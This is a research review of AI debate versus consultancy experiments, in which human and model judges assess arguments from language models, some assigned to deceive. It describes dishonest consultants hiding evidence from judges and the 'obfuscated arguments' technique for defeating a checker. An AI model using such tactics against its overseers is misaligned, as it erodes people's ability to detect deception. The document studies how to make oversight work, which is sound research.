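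$$P(\text{agree}) = pc + (1-p)(1-c) = (1-c) + (2c-1)\,p.$$

If the consensus is right 90% of the time, a worker who is 10 percentage points more accurate than another will agree with it 8 points more often. If the consensus is right half the time, agreement is unrelated to accuracy, and if it is right less often than that, the least accurate workers agree with it most. Agreement was a good substitute for accuracy in this case. The researchers later checked the correct answers and found that ranking workers by agreement or by accuracy gave very similar results. On questions where most people make the same mistake, screening by agreement would remove the few workers who avoid it.

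Luck also affected the workers' scores. For a worker who is right 80% of the time, a score based on 24 questions has a standard error of about 8 points. Each consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend, so some workers faced deceptive consultants more often than others and so probably disagreed with the consensus more often.

The workers who remained read closely enough to reach the answer most workers gave, and could explain their reasons clearly. Neither measure tested whether they could question an evasive adviser well. But because agreement tracked accuracy closely, Khan and colleagues removed roughly the same people they would have removed using the answer key.

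### The test phase

The judges were well practised when the main experiment began on 20 December 2023. Over the preceding weeks they had made 2,362 judgements, about 112 each, in seven smaller trials that the researchers used to refine their prompts and models. The main experiment lasted four weeks and produced 953 judgements on 47 new questions. Judges received no feedback on their answers after the initial training.

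GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, argued in every session. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the model without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. Sessions lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per round for each debater and 300 for a consultant. The researchers rotated the protocols so that no judge saw the same story twice and different judges saw the same question under different protocols.

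Khan and colleagues ran debate and consultancy in static and interactive versions. In the static versions, the judge read a finished transcript. For static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant in the judge's place. In the interactive versions, the human judge could comment or ask questions after each round, and waited up to a minute for the reply. At the end, judges gave a probability between 5% and 95%, other than 50%, and explained their decision in writing.

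Debate beat consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). Unaided judges had scored 60% in a separate trial with different questions, so both protocols appear to have helped. If half of the 953 judgements came from each protocol, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{476} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{476}} = 0.10 \pm 0.05.$$

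The true gap is therefore probably between 5 and 15 points, a narrower range than the 0 to 21 points for human debaters in 2023. The calculation treats the judgements as independent, although they came from only 21 people and 47 questions.

Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. The weaker statistical result for the interactive version suggests that judges did somewhat better in consultancy when they asked their own questions, but the researchers found no significant differences between static and interactive sessions.

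The annotators were also more cautious than the university judges, who had been overconfident when they felt most certain. In debates, the annotators were right more often than their stated confidence implied. Keeping only the static-debate judgements made with at least 75% confidence left about 65% of them and raised accuracy to 94%. The calibration game may explain the annotators' caution, but they also couldn't report more than 95% confidence.

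Sixteen annotators answered a survey partway through the trials. Twelve found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and thirteen said they relied mostly on quotations. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round.

### Why the annotators chose wrong answers

Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong judgements by reading the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. They often assigned several causes to one judgement. The last two columns of the table give the estimated frequency of each error across all sessions, based on overall error rates of 12% in debate and 22% in consultancy.

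| Error | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies | All debates | All consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 74% | – | 16% |
| Judge believed a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | – | 14% | – | 3% |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% | 3% | 2% |
| Honest side chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% | 8% | 3% |
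| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 26% | – | 3% | – |
| Quotations could not easily show the right answer | 26% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

As in the 2023 study, the most common problem in consultancy was that the judge never saw the decisive passage. If no contrary evidence appeared, the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it didn't exist.

This error affected about 16% of the annotators' consultancies and 14% of those at New York University, although the judges and consultants were very different. The similarity suggests that the main cause is relying on a single adviser. The researchers classed it as a judge's error, but the human judge in the static version could not ask for anything, so some of these failures reflect the questions GPT-4-Turbo asked.

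When judges chose the wrong answer in a debate, the honest debater was more often at fault than the judge. The story often contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the debater overlooked it or repeated an earlier quotation. Khan and colleagues concluded that weak debaters, rather than weak judges, limited accuracy.

Their counts show roughly how much better judging could have helped. Inattention, faulty logic, false intuitions and accidental wrong choices contributed to at most 36% of the wrong debates, or about 4% of all debates. Without these mistakes, judges would have reached about 92% accuracy at best on the same transcripts. In consultancy, the same mistakes and excessive trust contributed to at most 35% of the wrong judgements, or about 8% of all sessions. More careful reading could therefore have helped at least as much in consultancy as in debate, so there is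 little sign that debate's advantage depended on unusually careful judges.

### GPT-4 before two groups of judges

Both research teams tested GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that can read long texts, with human judges. This is the closest available comparison between two human judge populations. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges scored 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. Khan and colleagues used it in their first trial, which collected 567 judgements on 32 questions. In that trial, they did not yet select the most persuasive of several arguments or have the model revise its arguments after criticism.

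In the trials with GPT-4 models, the annotators judged static debates with 86% to 92% accuracy, and they were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in every trial that had both. With GPT-4-32k arguing, they were therefore 8 to 14 points more accurate in debates than the university judges, who did better with consultancy.

Chance could explain much of the difference between these results. With only 87 debates, the university judges' true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 69% to 87%. The two groups may have been equally good if the annotators scored 86% in the first trial, but chance is a less likely explanation if they scored 92%. The two-point lead for consultancy at New York University was also too uncertain to rule out an advantage for debate.

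The experiments differed in several other ways.

| | University judges | Annotators in the first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 750 characters per debater's turn, double for consultants | None enforced |
| Number of rounds | Judge decided; average 3.8 in debate, 4.2 in consultancy | Three |
| Judge could ask questions | Always | Only in interactive sessions |
| Feedback on answers | After every session | Only during initial training |
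| Incentive | Hourly wage and a leaderboard | Hourly wage |

The length limits matter most for the ranking of debate against consultancy. Khan and colleagues enforced no limits until their fifth trial and did not give consultants double the space until their sixth. In the first trial, two debaters may well have produced about twice as much text as one consultant, and that alone could have put debate ahead. The researchers introduced the later limits to test this explanation, and debate still won, but by then they had also changed the model and its prompts.

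The fixed number of rounds may also have helped the annotators. Khan and colleagues chose three rounds partly to keep judges from stopping too early, as some of the university judges had.

The prompts may have affected how well GPT-4 argued. Michael and colleagues gave the model the rules and two complete sample sessions between people. Their printed prompt appears to set two different limits on quotation, 50 words for a debater (the character limit divided by five) and 250 words. This may be one reason GPT-4 quoted so little in their debates. Khan and colleagues told debaters to list possible quotations before writing and gave them separate advice for each round, but they revised their prompts several times after the first trial, so they may have added some of these improvements after it.

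Both teams showed judges which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues also showed debaters the results of their check in later rounds, so a debater could point out that an opponent's quotation had failed.

The annotators may also have had slightly clearer questions, because Khan and colleagues required unhurried readers to agree that each question was unambiguous and checked every pair of answers by hand. Michael and colleagues blamed a bad question for 13% of the human debates that judges got wrong, or about 2% of all human debates, so clearer questions could account for perhaps two percentage points.

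The missing optimisation probably doesn't explain the university judges' lower accuracy, because the first trial with the annotators also lacked it and their accuracy was in the same range as in later trials. The choice of debater clearly did affect accuracy. When Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 argued before the annotators in January 2024, judges were less accurate in debates than in any of the trials with GPT-4 models. Neither team tested the effect of the judges by having different groups of people judge the same debates.

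The judges could therefore account for all, some or none of the difference in accuracy. Judges probably do not need experience of competitive debating, since Pareto did not recruit for it and the annotators still did at least as well as the university group in debates with the same model.

The university judges may have had an advantage in consultancy, though. In their feedback meetings, they discussed how to expose GPT-4 in particular, such as by threatening to vote against it unless it replied only with quotations. They also learned to treat arguments with few quotations as a sign of dishonesty. Annotators reading finished consultancies couldn't make such threats, and without feedback they had no reliable way to learn which signs to trust. If this training helped the university judges more in consultancy than in debate, it would have narrowed the gap between the protocols, but nobody has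 tested whether it did.

### Whether debate is robust to judge skill

Khan and colleagues write that their results indicate that debate is "robust to variation in judge skill". Their evidence is that debate beat consultancy with human judges and with the language models they tried, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo. The ranking of the protocols therefore held across these judges, but accuracy did vary with skill. Stronger model judges were more accurate in debates but hardly better in consultancies, so the gap between the protocols grew.

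The evidence from people is much narrower because the same 21 annotators took part in trial after trial. Debate's repeated wins show that the ranking held when prompts, argument length and debaters changed, but not that it would hold with different judges. Comparing the annotators with language models doesn't settle this either, because people and models differ in much more than skill.

An unscreened group would probably include more careless judges, but carelessness alone shouldn't reverse the ranking. Suppose a judge guesses without reading in a fraction $g$ of sessions, and otherwise has accuracy $a_D$ in debate and $a_C$ in consultancy. The protocol gap is then

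$$\left[(1-g)\,a_D + \tfrac{g}{2}\right] - \left[(1-g)\,a_C + \tfrac{g}{2}\right] = (1-g)(a_D - a_C).$$

If the annotators had guessed in 30% of sessions, their accuracy would have fallen to about 77% in debate and 70% in consultancy. Debate's lead would have shrunk from ten percentage points to seven.

Other weaknesses could affect one protocol more than the other. Gullible judges might benefit more from debate, because someone who believes whatever an adviser says will score 50% in consultancy but can't believe both sides of a debate. Someone who loses track of two conflicting arguments, or sides with the more fluent writer, might do better with a single consultant. The gap between debate and consultancy could therefore be larger, smaller or even reversed in an unscreened group, depending on which weaknesses were most common.

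Results from the 21 annotators can't show which of these would happen, because the screening removed the people most likely to have such weaknesses. The nine rejected workers judged hard questions under both protocols during the screening week, but they made only about 108 judgments in total under each, so even a separate analysis of their results would have a margin of error of about 12 points on the gap between debate and consultancy. Results from the Mechanical Turk workers of 2022 can't show it either, because those workers had passed a reading test and never judged consultancies. A direct test would give the same finished transcripts to every applicant, then compare the gap among those who pass the screening with the gap among those who fail.

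## Differences between individual judges within one study

Comparing the judges who were university debaters with those who were hired annotators provides little evidence about judge skill, because the debaters, rules and questions also differed. Judges within one study mostly share these conditions, so if some are much more accurate than others, the most likely reason is something about the judges. In the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, judges differed more in consultancy than in debate.

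Even within a study, conditions are only roughly equal. The New York University judges worked on different questions, so some may have had easier ones. If question difficulty mattered a lot, two judges given the same question would usually both be right or both be wrong, so results would vary less within a question than overall. Michael and colleagues found no sign of this. The variance in whether a judge was right was 0.13 across all human debates and averaged 0.15 among debates on the same question. But they had only about 1.5 debates per question, so the check could have missed a moderate effect.

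A single study also covers a narrow range of people. The university judges were mostly debaters, and the annotators had all passed a screening. Judges within either group probably differed less from one another than people in general do.

### The best judges at New York University

The two most accurate university judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. The other judges were right in about 80% of theirs (94 of 118), compared with 84% for the whole group. The top half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time.

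Both of the top judges belonged to the research team. Six of the paper's seven authors took part as debaters and judges. One of the top two mentioned their record in the Alignment Forum discussion of the study and guessed that more careful judging could raise debate accuracy to at least 90%. They expected flawed questions to limit accuracy beyond that.

The error counts make this guess plausible. Judges would have needed to get nine more debates right to reach 90%, and they missed a clear argument from the honest side in about nine. Some of those debates had other problems too, so closer attention alone might not have led to the right decision in all of them.

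However, the two researchers may have had advantages besides care. They had helped design the experiment and knew how QuALITY's writers produced their questions. This helped because judges had to pick the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, even when the question was ambiguous or mistaken. Michael and colleagues considered this knowledge essential for judging and explained the process to all participants, but people who had worked with the dataset for months probably understood it better than people who had only heard an explanation.

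Luck also played a part in the two researchers' scores. If they judged 18 debates each, a judge with average accuracy would have had about a 5% chance of matching either record. That would be fairly strong evidence of skill if someone had named the two in advance, but it is weaker because they were the best of up to 19 judges. Many of the others judged too few debates for their scores to mean much. The others averaged about eight each, and a judge who is right 84% of the time would get all eight right about a quarter of the time. Another of the researchers added in the same discussion that the top two did worse in the other three settings, although the numbers were small.

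### A model of judge skill

To separate skill from luck, one has to compare the spread in judges' scores with the spread that chance alone would produce. The statistical model that Michael and colleagues used to check their main result does this. It is a mixed-effects model, which means that it combines effects that are the same for everyone with effects that vary from judge to judge. It treats a judge's general skill, $u_j$, and particular strength or weakness in one setting, $u_{sj}$, as normally distributed around zero:

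$$u_j \sim N(0, \sigma_0^2), \qquad u_{sj} \sim N(0, \sigma_s^2).$$

The effects add up as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge is right. An average judge has log-odds of 1.8 in human debate, and the setting effect, $\beta_s = -0.7$, lowers this to 1.1 in human consultancy.

General skill raises or lowers a judge's log-odds by the same amount in all four settings. Its estimated variance is 0.2, so one standard deviation is about 0.45. The variance of the setting-specific term differs between settings.

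If the two kinds of skill are independent, their variances add. In human consultancy the total is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.71. A judge one standard deviation below average therefore has log-odds of 1.1 − 0.71 = 0.39 and is right 60% of the time, while a judge one standard deviation above average has log-odds of 1.81 and is right 86% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for every setting.

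| Setting | $\beta_s$ | $\sigma_s^2$ | One SD below average | Average judge | One SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0 | 0 | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | −0.7 | 0.3 | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-4 debate | −0.5 | 0.6 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 0.0 | 2.8 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

The stronger judge's accuracy is about 10 points higher than the weaker judge's in human debate, 26 points higher in human consultancy and 45 points higher in GPT-4 consultancy. In GPT-4 consultancy, the weaker judge does barely better than chance and the stronger one is almost always right. The average judge in that setting scores 86%, but judges were right in only 80% of sessions, because weak judges fall much further below 86% than strong judges can rise above it.

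The university judges' tricks for exposing GPT-4 may explain some of this spread, since a judge who had learned to ask for a summary of the whole story had a large advantage over one who hadn't. If so, part of the variation between judges comes from whether they did their consultancies before or after the group had worked out what to ask.

### Judges who would do better with the other protocol

The model also gives a rough idea of how often the protocol ranking would differ between individuals. General skill affects both protocols equally in log-odds, so it cancels out when one compares a judge's debates with the same judge's consultancies. When people argue, the debate advantage averages 0.7 and has a variance of 0.3. The share of judges who would do better in consultancy is therefore

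$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.7}{\sqrt{0.3}}\right) = \Phi(-1.28) \approx 0.10,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a normal distribution below a given value. About one judge in ten would do better with a single human consultant than with two human debaters.

With GPT-4 arguing, consultancy has an average advantage of 0.5, but individual differences are much larger, with a combined variance of 0.6 + 2.8 = 3.4. By the same calculation, about four judges in ten would do better in debate, so the average ranking would be a poor guide to which protocol suits a particular judge.

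Judges with more general skill also gain less from debate. A judge one standard deviation below average in general skill, with no particular strength in either setting, would score 66% in human consultancy and 80% in human debate. A similar judge one standard deviation above average would score 82% and 90%. Debate's advantage shrinks from 14 points to 8 because the calculation uses log-odds, and the same difference in log-odds amounts to fewer percentage points near 100%. The researchers didn't observe this pattern separately.

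These estimates rest on very few judgements. There were at most 19 judges, who each judged on average about five human consultancies and four GPT-4 consultancies. A judge with a true accuracy of 80% has roughly a 40% chance of getting four out of four and an 18% chance of getting no more than two, so equally skilled judges would have very different scores. The model allows for this, but it can't estimate the remaining variation precisely. If the true variance were zero instead of the estimated 0.3, every judge would do better in human debate, while if it were 1.0, about a quarter would do better in consultancy.

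Michael and colleagues used human debate as the model's reference setting and fixed its extra variance at zero instead of estimating it. If the two kinds of skill are independent, every other setting must then have at least as much variation as human debate, so the model could never have shown less variation in consultancy. The larger spread in human consultancy is therefore weak evidence by itself. The figure for GPT-4 consultancy is harder to dismiss because it is much larger and also exceeds the figure for GPT-4 debate, which they estimated freely.

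### Variation among the annotators

Khan and colleagues' 21 judges allow a fairer comparison because they all received the same batch of 47 questions and each made a similar number of judgements, about 23 in debate and 23 in consultancy. Because some judges faced more dishonest consultants than others, the researchers calculated each judge's accuracy with honest and dishonest consultants separately and averaged the two.

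Accuracy and Brier scores varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy. The Brier score is a judge's average penalty under the quadratic rule from the annotators' training. Nearly all the extra variation in consultancy came from sessions with dishonest consultants. When the consultant was honest, judges differed about as much as in debate.

One possible reason is that people differ in how readily they trust an adviser. Suppose a trusting judge accepts 95% of honest consultants and 55% of dishonest ones, while a wary judge accepts 90% and 25%. The trusting judge is then right about 45% of dishonest consultants, and the wary judge about 75%. If half the consultants are honest, the trusting judge's overall accuracy is 70% and the wary judge's is 82.5%. In debate, a general tendency to trust applies to both sides and largely cancels out.

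Skill at asking questions can't explain all of the variation between annotators in consultancy, because the analysis also included static sessions, in which GPT-4-Turbo had already asked the questions. Annotators reading a finished consultancy could still differ in how suspicious they were of it.

But some of the variation is chance, and chance affects consultancy more. If equally skilled judges each judged 23 debates, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Each judge saw only 11 or 12 dishonest consultants and was less accurate with them, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 12 to 15 points in those scores. Khan and colleagues compared raw scores without subtracting the variation due to chance, so the true difference in variation between debate and consultancy is smaller than the one they plotted.

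They also compared accuracy between questions. Accuracy again varied more in consultancy than in debate, but the contrast was weaker than it was between judges. Chance should inflate the contrast about equally in both comparisons, which suggests that at least part of the difference between judges was real. This isn't conclusive, because differences in question difficulty could have hidden some of the contrast in the comparison between questions.

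### Pooling several judges

If judges make different mistakes, combining their answers should remove some of those mistakes. Each question in the main experiment had four to eight judgements under each protocol, and Khan and colleagues tested four ways to combine them. They tried taking the most confident judge's answer, taking the majority answer, adding up the confidence behind each answer, and squaring the confidences before adding them so that very confident judges counted for more.

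All four methods raised accuracy under every protocol, and weighting by confidence worked best. In debate, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The gap between 95% and 98% is about one question out of 47, so the differences between the methods are too small to matter. Pooling also helped judges with mistaken beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), where the accuracy of weighted votes rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it.

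The gain in debate is about what one would expect if the annotators' mistakes were unrelated. When each judge is independently right with probability $p = 0.88$, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.96,$$

and a majority of five is right about 99% of the time. If most of the mistakes had been on the same few difficult questions, pooling would have helped much less. This agrees with the finding at New York University that the choice of question had little effect on whether judges were right.

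Khan and colleagues left open whether pooling verdicts helps by cancelling out judges' errors or honest debaters' errors. In an interactive debate, each judge's questions lead to a different transcript. The honest debater may overlook the decisive passage in one transcript and quote it in another, and a pooled verdict draws on both. Weak arguments from the honest side were the most common problem in the debates that judges got wrong, so cancelling out debaters' errors could account for much of the gain from pooling.

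Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcript of each debate several times, with some randomness in its answers, and took the majority vote. This raised accuracy by four points, which removed about 19% of the errors, and using more than three votes didn't improve it further. Pooling the human judgements removed more than half of the errors. But several people differ from one another more than repeated answers from one model do, so the comparison can't show how much of the human gain came from having different transcripts. To find out, researchers would need several people to read each transcript and several transcripts for each question.

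In consultancy, taking the majority of GPT-4-Turbo's answers lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point. The model was right only 54% of the time in this setting, so dishonest consultants probably fooled it more than half the time. If a judge is usually wrong about a transcript, its majority answer will be wrong even more often than a single answer.

Pooling judgements helped the human judges in consultancy, but the judges in each pool had usually heard both sides between them, much as a debate judge does. The consultant's answer was assigned at random for each judgement, so the judges on one question usually included some who had heard the right answer defended and some who had heard the wrong one. Judges who all listened to the same dishonest consultant would not have this protection and might agree on the wrong answer.

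### Whether consultancy depends more on the judge

With human judges, consultancy results probably depend more on who is judging than debate results do. The two studies used different judges, advisers and methods of analysis, and they have different weaknesses. The university model fixed the extra variation in human debate at zero, while the annotators' scores include more chance variation in consultancy. Both studies also found large differences between judges in consultancy, as one would expect when only the judge can challenge the adviser.

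This doesn't fit easily with the researchers' expectation that better judging would mainly improve debate. In the forum discussion, they said that judges could have avoided many mistakes in debate by taking more care, but that mistakes in consultancy were harder to fix because the judge had been outmanoeuvred. But resisting a deceptive consultant is also a skill, and some judges seem much better at it than others. If training can teach that skill, consultancy has more to gain, and debate's lead would shrink.

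The opposite happened with language models, where stronger judges outperformed weaker ones mainly in debate. One explanation is that a single adviser easily persuaded even the best of those models, which left little room for differences between judges in consultancy.

Measuring differences between human judges more reliably would take many more sessions per judge. Researchers need roughly 33 sessions to measure one person's accuracy in consultancy to within about 15 percentage points either way, when the true figure is near 75%. The university judges averaged five sessions with human consultants, and the annotators averaged 23.

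## Judges with and without knowledge of the subject

A judge may be at a disadvantage because they can't see the evidence or because they can't follow the subject. Experiments that hide a story from the judge create only the first problem. A judge who hasn't read "The Cool War" can still understand a sentence quoted from it, so one good quotation may settle the question. By contrast, a physics derivation can be fully visible to a judge who doesn't know enough physics to tell whether it is right.

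In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 study, described hidden stories as a proxy. Ideally, researchers would test whether debate can raise non-experts to the level of experts, but he said repeatable tests of this are hard to design. Two teams have tried, one with computer code and the other with physics.

### Non-programmers judging code

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (Rein, 2024) described two pilots at New York University. The five judges, hired through Pareto, had no programming experience but were used to debates because they had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments.

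Each question showed a function (a short piece of code that turns an input into an output), an input and two possible outputs. GPT-4 had generated the wrong one. Judges could see all the code and look things up with a search box. Language models were the debaters and consultants. In each pilot, every judge did two debates and two consultancies, drawn from the same four questions.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
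|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | HumanEval (easier) | APPS (harder) |
| Model arguing | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Right in debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right in consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability on the right answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average probability on the right answer, consultancy | 82% | 70% |

Debate did not beat consultancy in either pilot. Across the two pilots, judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. If the protocols were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time, so these results don't show that consultancy is better.

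The judges' stated probabilities also show how badly the deceptive consultants did. In the second pilot, judges put an average of 65.6% on the right answer with truthful consultants and 87.5% with deceptive ones. The overall figure was 70%, so eight of the ten consultants must have been truthful, and a judge who believed every consultant would have scored 80%. Both deceptive consultants must have failed to convince their judges, because two probabilities can't average 87.5% if either is below 75%.

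The same arithmetic implies that the first pilot had five deceptive consultants, all of whom also failed. If these consultants had fooled judges 40% of the time, as deceptive human consultants did at New York University, the chance of seven failures in a row would be only about 3%.

### One question, line by line

Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were on the same question, which was whether a function called f returns 22 or 222 when x is 8 and base is 3. A non-programmer sees only the left-hand column below.

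| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ret = ""` | Start with an empty piece of text called ret |
| `while x > 0:` | Repeat the next two lines as long as x is above zero |
| `ret = str(x % base) + ret` | Divide x by base and write the remainder at the front of ret |
| `x -= base` | Subtract base from x |
| `return ret` | Give ret as the output |

Several of these symbols are misleading. The percent sign has nothing to do with percentages, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text instead of adding numbers. Quoting the code doesn't help the judge, who already has all of it and needs to know what it means.

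Dividing 8 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, and x falls to 5. Dividing 5 by 3 leaves 2 again, and x falls to 2. Since 2 is still above zero, the loop runs a third time, writes another 2 and lowers x to −1. The output is 222.

An adviser defending the answer 22 has to claim that the loop stops after two passes. An opponent can reply that x is still 2 at that point, and anyone can check that 2 is more than zero. Debate is meant to narrow a disagreement to a point this easy to check. At least one judge in the first pilot reported working through a computation step by step without help.

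Programmers might find this question harder because the function resembles a common exercise that rewrites a number in another base. The usual version divides x by the base on each pass, but this one subtracts. A programmer who recognises the exercise could answer 22, which is 8 in base 3, without tracing the code. If the answer key also came from the usual version, the two verdicts Rein counted as wrong were right, and any Rein counted as right on this question were wrong.

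### Advisers who couldn't lie well

Rein blamed the result on the models. GPT-4 Turbo argued in generalities and rarely stated the value of a variable. One consultant defended a plainly wrong output by saying that the function's test was metaphorical. The judge, who had repeatedly asked for evidence, took the evasion as a sign of deceit and didn't need to know programming to do so.

Claude 3 Opus refused to argue if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers removed those hints. On easy questions, it still often refused or switched to the right answer. Harder questions reduced this problem but led the honest debaters to make more mistakes. The researchers also gave each model a step-by-step record of the program running, and altered the dishonest side's copy to support the wrong output. This helped only slightly.

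Debate can do worse than consultancy when both debaters make faulty arguments. Elasky and Nakasako tested model judges on coding and reasoning tasks, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. The judges tended to accept plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong.

The search box was meant to give judges an outside check on the debaters' claims, as verified quotations do in experiments on stories. Without one, a dishonest debater could invent rules for the programming language. But judges made fewer than two searches per debate on average, and some searched only for the name of a variable, which has no meaning outside the function. A commenter suggested that judges could have asked both debaters what to search for.

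Rein dropped the project but did not consider it evidence against debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, nevertheless lists the findings as mostly negative. Rein's reading is more convincing, because judges in consultancy made only one mistake in 20 sessions, so debate could hardly have done better. The pilots therefore provide little evidence about non-experts facing an adviser who can deceive them.

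### Physics questions and good judges

OpenAI researchers had met more capable deceivers in 2019, when people argued both sides. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight.)

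The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They first planned to compare debate with a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer, which is close to consultancy. They abandoned this plan partly because Mechanical Turk workers rushed the task. Debates still didn't work reliably with better judges who could question the debaters, or when very able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

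A judge's knowledge of the subject mattered partly because debaters could exploit ambiguous terms. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes, so its displacement increases and water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that of the ice and air together does not. The dishonest debater switched between the two meanings when convenient, and the honest debater had little space to explain this to a judge new to the subject. A judge who knew physics might have asked at once which displacement the debater meant.

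In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano later described how they screened judges for this work. Applicants had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The test selected people who reason carefully but don't know the subject, a combination most studies don't select for. Barnes and Christiano published no accuracy figures for these judges and did not compare them with people who knew physics.

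### When nobody can find the mistake

The harder problem was what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments that both debaters know to be wrong somewhere, although neither can say where. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that nobody present can settle and asserts two things:

$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \Rightarrow F.$$

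Because F is false, exactly one of these is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. An honest debater who can't tell whether A is true knows that one of them is false but can't say which.

The dishonest debater can then repeat the trick on each assertion, which doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false. After $n$ rounds there are $2^n$ claims, so a judge who checks one at random finds the false one with probability $2^{-n}$. With five rounds, that is one in 32, or about 3%. The honest debater can say only that each claim is about 97% likely to be true, while the dishonest debater says 100%. In the physics debates, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a claim to side with the honest debater.

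Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments about physics, and each already had around 30 claims. A dishonest opponent can insist that one of the claims must be wrong, and the judge then sees much the same dispute as when an honest debater says this about a dishonest argument.

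A judge who knew the subject might be suspicious of the whole argument. They wouldn't necessarily find the false step, since the honest debater also knows the subject and can't find it. But physicists learn from experience that some ways of setting up a problem make it needlessly messy, and they may be unable to justify this to a layperson. A judge with similar experience wouldn't need the justification. One of the researchers told a reader that the team had not systematically shown the transcripts to other experts.

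Theorists have since tried to fix the problem of obfuscated arguments by changing the rules of debate instead of the judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns a probability to each. The first debater must then show where those probabilities are wrong, and loses if neither side can find a flaw. An obfuscated argument therefore no longer wins by default. This guarantee holds only for arguments whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities change slightly, and some sound arguments may not meet that condition.

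### Judges qualified in the subject

No debate or consultancy trial published by early October 2026 appears to have used human judges qualified in the subject, although one may exist outside the AI literature, such as in law. Carro and colleagues recruited people without expertise in the specialist topics they judged, and the human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) were also laypeople.

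One hypothesis is that judges who know the subject have less room to improve under either protocol. Suppose laypeople score 50% unaided, specialists score 85%, and the ceiling is 95%. Suppose also that debate recovers 70% of the points between the unaided score and the ceiling, and consultancy recovers 50%. Laypeople then score 81.5% with debate and 72.5% with consultancy, a gap of nine points. Specialists score 92% and 90%, a gap of only two points, even though each protocol recovers the same share of the available points for both groups.

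Judges' own knowledge can also make a protocol look better than it is. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suggested that participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy raises accuracy without any skill at judging arguments. However, people may also have talked longer about the questions they found hardest, which could explain why longer conversations led to fewer correct answers.

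Another hypothesis is that specialists are better at catching a lone consultant's false claims. If specialists caught 80% of deceptive human consultants, instead of the university judges' 60%, and matched those judges on truthful ones, accuracy in consultancy would rise from 74% to 84%, the same as in human debate in that study. The gap between debate and consultancy would then disappear unless specialists also did better in debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes two ways a person can miss a false claim, by using a check that the claim happens to pass or by carrying out a good check wrongly. Specialists might be less likely to do either.

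Doctors using diagnostic software provide indirect evidence, although the software doesn't argue and is usually right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors of ear medicine accepted the software's diagnosis in 66% of cases where it differed from their own, compared with 84% for senior trainees and 80% for junior ones. When they rejected it, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, senior trainees in 14 of 30, and junior trainees in 8 of 48. The professors deferred less often than the senior trainees but were no better at choosing when to reject the software's diagnosis.

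*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) also found that physicians were much less accurate on cases the software got wrong. But this was true even when they had not seen its prediction, so those cases were probably harder for everyone.

Subject knowledge could also increase debate's advantage at first, because judges benefit from a rebuttal only if they can follow it. Irving and Askell proposed in 2019 that debate helps judges only above some minimum level of ability, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reported such a threshold for model judges. Complete beginners might then gain little from debate, people with some training the most, and specialists little because they already know the subject.

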